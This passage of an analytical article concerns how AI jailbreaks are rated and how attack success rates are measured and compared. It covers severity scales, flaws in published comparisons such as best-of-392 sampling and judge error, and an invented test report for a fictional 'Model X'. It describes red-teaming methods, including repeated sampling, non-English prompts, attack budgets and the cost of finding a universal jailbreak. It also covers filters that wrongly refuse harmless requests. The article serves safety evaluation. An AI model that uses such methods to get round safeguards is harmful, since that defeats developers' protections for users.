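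Anthropic then proposed a severity scale. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a similar one. Both scales cover only cyber jailbreaks. The Forum's scale gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. The table is based on Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
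|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by a knowledgeable person | A novice can automate the task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

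The capability scores measure severity and the ease scores measure likelihood. The framework adds them to give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other scores can change the rating.

Levels can be added even though the harm formula multiplies, as long as each step on a scale stands for the same multiple, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Anthropic describes the levels in its draft as exponential, with each several times more serious than the one below. Nobody has yet shown that a step in ease of discovery changes the risk by as much as a step in capability gain.

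Both scales measure capability gain against whatever else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

That is reasonable for deciding what to fix, but it makes the scores a poor measure of progress. A jailbreak's rating can fall because a competitor releases a model with weak safeguards. Each developer could then excuse its own weaknesses by pointing to everyone else's.

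*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article by Resilient Cyber, looks for lessons in software security. Security teams use separate tools to rate a software flaw's severity (CVSS), estimate the chance that someone will exploit it (EPSS), and decide what to do about it (SSVC). AI developers may need separate tools too. A severity rating describes one jailbreak, so it can't replace a measure of how often a model fails.

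The Forum's framework is also unfinished. The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 for now and is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

### When can two attack success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately.

One of their examples fails the first condition. A study reported that, against the same model, its new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an existing attack on 31%. The researchers had sampled 392 responses to each request for the new attack and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but had generated only one response for the existing attack. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response on each try, 392 tries will produce at least one 98% of the time.

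Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often an attacker could succeed just by repeating a prompt. They sent 160 published prompts, with no jailbreak, to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an old open-weight model. When they sampled 50 responses per prompt at a very high temperature, 83% of the prompts produced at least one response that the judge counted as harmful. In the study that had published the prompts, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference is only approximate, but it suggests that the jailbreak's sophistication added little.

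Some of those prompts weren't harmful. The set included ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, might in seven, and would not in two, so a high success rate on such prompts is little evidence of danger.

The judge can make two equally safe models appear to differ in safety. Suppose both give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. If its errors are mostly missed harm for one model and mostly false alarms for the other, the measured rates of harmful responses could be 46% and 60%.

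Changing the judge has also reversed the ranking of real models. In one published comparison, an attack succeeded less often against Claude Haiku than against Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge (24% vs. 40%), but more often according to a language-model judge (64% vs. 36%).

These examples come from well-known studies of models that are now old, and Chouldechova and colleagues don't estimate how many published comparisons have such flaws. They also exempt red teaming that only aims to show that a failure is possible. One working universal jailbreak is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, but a company needs comparable rates to claim that its model is twice as safe as a competitor's.

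### Which measure suits which decision?

| Decision | Most useful measure | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday deployment | Safe rate on plain requests, weighted by actual use | Rate of wrongly refused harmless requests |
| Release of a model with dangerous capabilities | Worst-case safe rate and cost of finding a universal jailbreak, for each domain | Results with filters on and off |
| Purchase | Separate rates for harmful and harmless requests, in the buyer's own set-up | Results in the buyer's languages |
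| Regulation | Result of an independent test with a fixed attack budget | Full records of the test |
| Tracking progress | Change on the same requests, attacks and judge | Results on new attacks |

For everyday deployment, how often a model's safeguards block low-risk or harmless requests matters as much as the failure rate. Anthropic's cyber filters for Fable 5 block many low-risk requests and some harmless ones as a safety margin, which the company made larger than for earlier models. These filters could frustrate a team of security engineers, while most other customers would barely notice them.

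The decision to release a powerful model depends first on what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers set capability thresholds and add safeguards when a model crosses one and could enable serious harm without them. An attacker may gain little by breaking the safeguards on a model below the threshold, but for a model above it, a good average safety score is not reassuring if someone can buy a reliable jailbreak for a few hundred dollars, as FAR.AI's tests suggested for two of four models.

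Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, presents an index meant for buyers in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five tests into one score, which averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals.

An average of refusal and helpfulness scores can hide a choice that the buyer should make. If refusals had two thirds of the weight, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92.7, the same as a model that refused 90% and answered 98%. A children's service might prefer the stricter model, while a research library might prefer the more helpful one.

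The index also leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right response depends more on judgment or context. A bank choosing a model to handle loan applications would need other tests.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models without added filters. This approach shows what a motivated attacker could get from a model, but it may understate the safety of an open model that a buyer runs behind a good filter. The unfiltered result still matters to companies that host a model themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, as saying that these companies want to know the model is reasonably well behaved by default.

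If a regulator only set a minimum average under attack, developers would have an incentive to include weak attacks. It would be better for the regulator to specify the attacks or the attack budget and have someone other than the developer run the test. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines attacks that a frontier model should withstand, is a possible starting point. FAR.AI acknowledges that passing doesn't make a model secure. Developers can also train against a published list, so a regulator could add attacks that it keeps private.

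The European Union takes a broader approach in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has a chapter on safety and security. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew mainly on that chapter to write a sample safety framework, which has sections on identifying risks and sorting them into tiers. METR doesn't believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels, and warns that it may not fully comply with the code. A framework describes how a company intends to manage risk, so a regulator still needs test results to see whether the safeguards work.

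Tracking progress requires stable tests, but attacks go out of date. For versions after 0.7 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons (2026) proposes to revise its classification of attacks as new ones appear while keeping results comparable over time. It also wants to publish attacks as code that others can rerun. Testers could compare scores across versions more reliably by running some old models on the new test. If last year's model scores 80% on the old version and 70% on the new one, the new version is harder, and a new model that scores 75% on it is probably better than last year's.

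### A reporting template

The template below covers an invented test of an invented model. All intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Model X, build of 2 November 2026, through the developer's paid service; reasoning on, temperature 1, no added instructions |
| Threat model | One person with a paid account and no inside access uses a program that rewrites refused requests; the developer doesn't ban the account |
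| Requests | 100 about fraud and 100 about cyberattacks, each in English and Thai, as text alone and as text with an image |
| Attempts allowed | 100 conversations for each version of a request, with up to five messages each |
| Judge and its error | A language model with published instructions; on 600 hand-labelled responses from this test, it wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones and missed 8% of harmful ones; people confirmed every success |
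| Refusals | Safe, unless harmful content follows |
| Filters | On; with filters off, attacks succeeded on 61% of English text requests within 100 attempts (54.1 to 67.5) |
| Cost to break | $825 for the English text attacks, or $16.50 per successful request; a separate $6,000 search found no universal jailbreak |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 12 of 200, or 6.0% (3.5 to 10.2) |

The next table gives the share of the 200 English text requests that drew at least one harmful response with filters on, in percent.

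| Attempts per request | Plain request, repeated | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (0.1 to 2.8) | 2.0 (0.8 to 5.0) |
| 10 | 1.5 (0.5 to 4.3) | 9.0 (5.8 to 13.8) |
| 100 | 4.5 (2.4 to 8.3) | 25.0 (19.5 to 31.4) |

The column for repeated plain requests is the baseline that Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. Repetition alone gets an attacker to 4.5% after 100 attempts, so the attack adds about 20 percentage points.

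The cell table shows how many of the 100 requests in each category drew a harmful response within 100 attempts.

| Version of the request | Fraud | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| English, text | 34 | 16 |
| English, text with image | 30 | 12 |
| Thai, text | 41 | 29 |
| Thai, text with image | 33 | 14 |
| Any of the four versions | 52 | 37 |

The interval is 7.0 to 19.8 for the lowest cell and 31.9 to 50.8 for the highest. An attacker who can choose the language and format succeeds on 89 of the 200 requests, or 44.5% (37.8 to 51.4), compared with 25% in English text alone. The worst-case safe rate is therefore 55.5%. Part of the difference comes from extra attempts, since four versions allow 400 instead of 100.

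The human check is essential because, over 100 attempts, even a 1% false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than real successes. The check doesn't recover harmful responses that the judge missed, so the true success rates may be slightly higher than reported.

Different readers would use different parts of the template. A shop considering Model X for customer service would look mainly at the 0.5% failure rate on single plain requests and the 6% of harmless requests refused. A developer worried about cyberattacks would look at the 37 requests that failed in at least one version and ask how much real help those answers gave.

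Testers should keep the individual responses and verdicts as well as the totals, so that a reader who prefers another way of counting can recalculate the rates. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their analysis because existing records weren't detailed enough.

### What developers and testers publish now

Developers' reports cover different parts of this template. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 covers refusals and filters, and Anthropic's well-being results for the older Claude Opus 4.5 cover harmless requests that the model refused. Google DeepMind reports its image-input result for Gemini 3 Flash only as a change from an earlier model. None of these results shows what repeated attempts would achieve.

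Test results can differ greatly with and without filters. Business Standard reports that Anthropic tested one set of filters on 10,000 jailbreak prompts and found that the filters cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The lower figure describes the product that customers use, while the higher one matters if someone steals the model or bypasses the filters.

Scale AI's Fortress comes closer to the template in some respects, because it reports the risk score with a margin of error and gives the share of harmless prompts refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, both long superseded, shared first place in one version of the ranking, with overlapping margins. But o3 refused 7% of the harmless prompts, about a third of Claude's share, so a buyer could reasonably prefer it.

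Scale AI calculates the Fortress risk score by averaging the scores of individual responses, so it isn't an attack success rate. For each prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains particular harmful information. A panel of three AI models answers them by majority vote, and the response's score is the percentage of "yes" answers. A risk score of 20 could mean that one response in five contained all the harmful information and the rest contained none, or that every response contained a fifth of it. Publishing the spread of scores would distinguish these cases.

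The three judges (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also appear in the ranking. A judge may favour its own answers, though the majority vote limits the effect.

Gray Swan reports the number of attempts beside its success rates and keeps a public log of changes. But its test items are private, so outsiders can't check whether every request is harmful. Scale AI compromises by publishing 500 of its prompts and keeping others private.

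Outsiders' freedom to publish what they find also depends on the type of risk. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Anthropic lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with the company. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is much more closed. AI Frontiers attributes the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, not to the severity of the risks. Secrecy is easier to justify for weapons, since a published jailbreak could help someone build one. But it also makes readers take more on trust in the domain where a single failure could do the most harm. An independent tester with access to the full results could check them without publishing the attacks.
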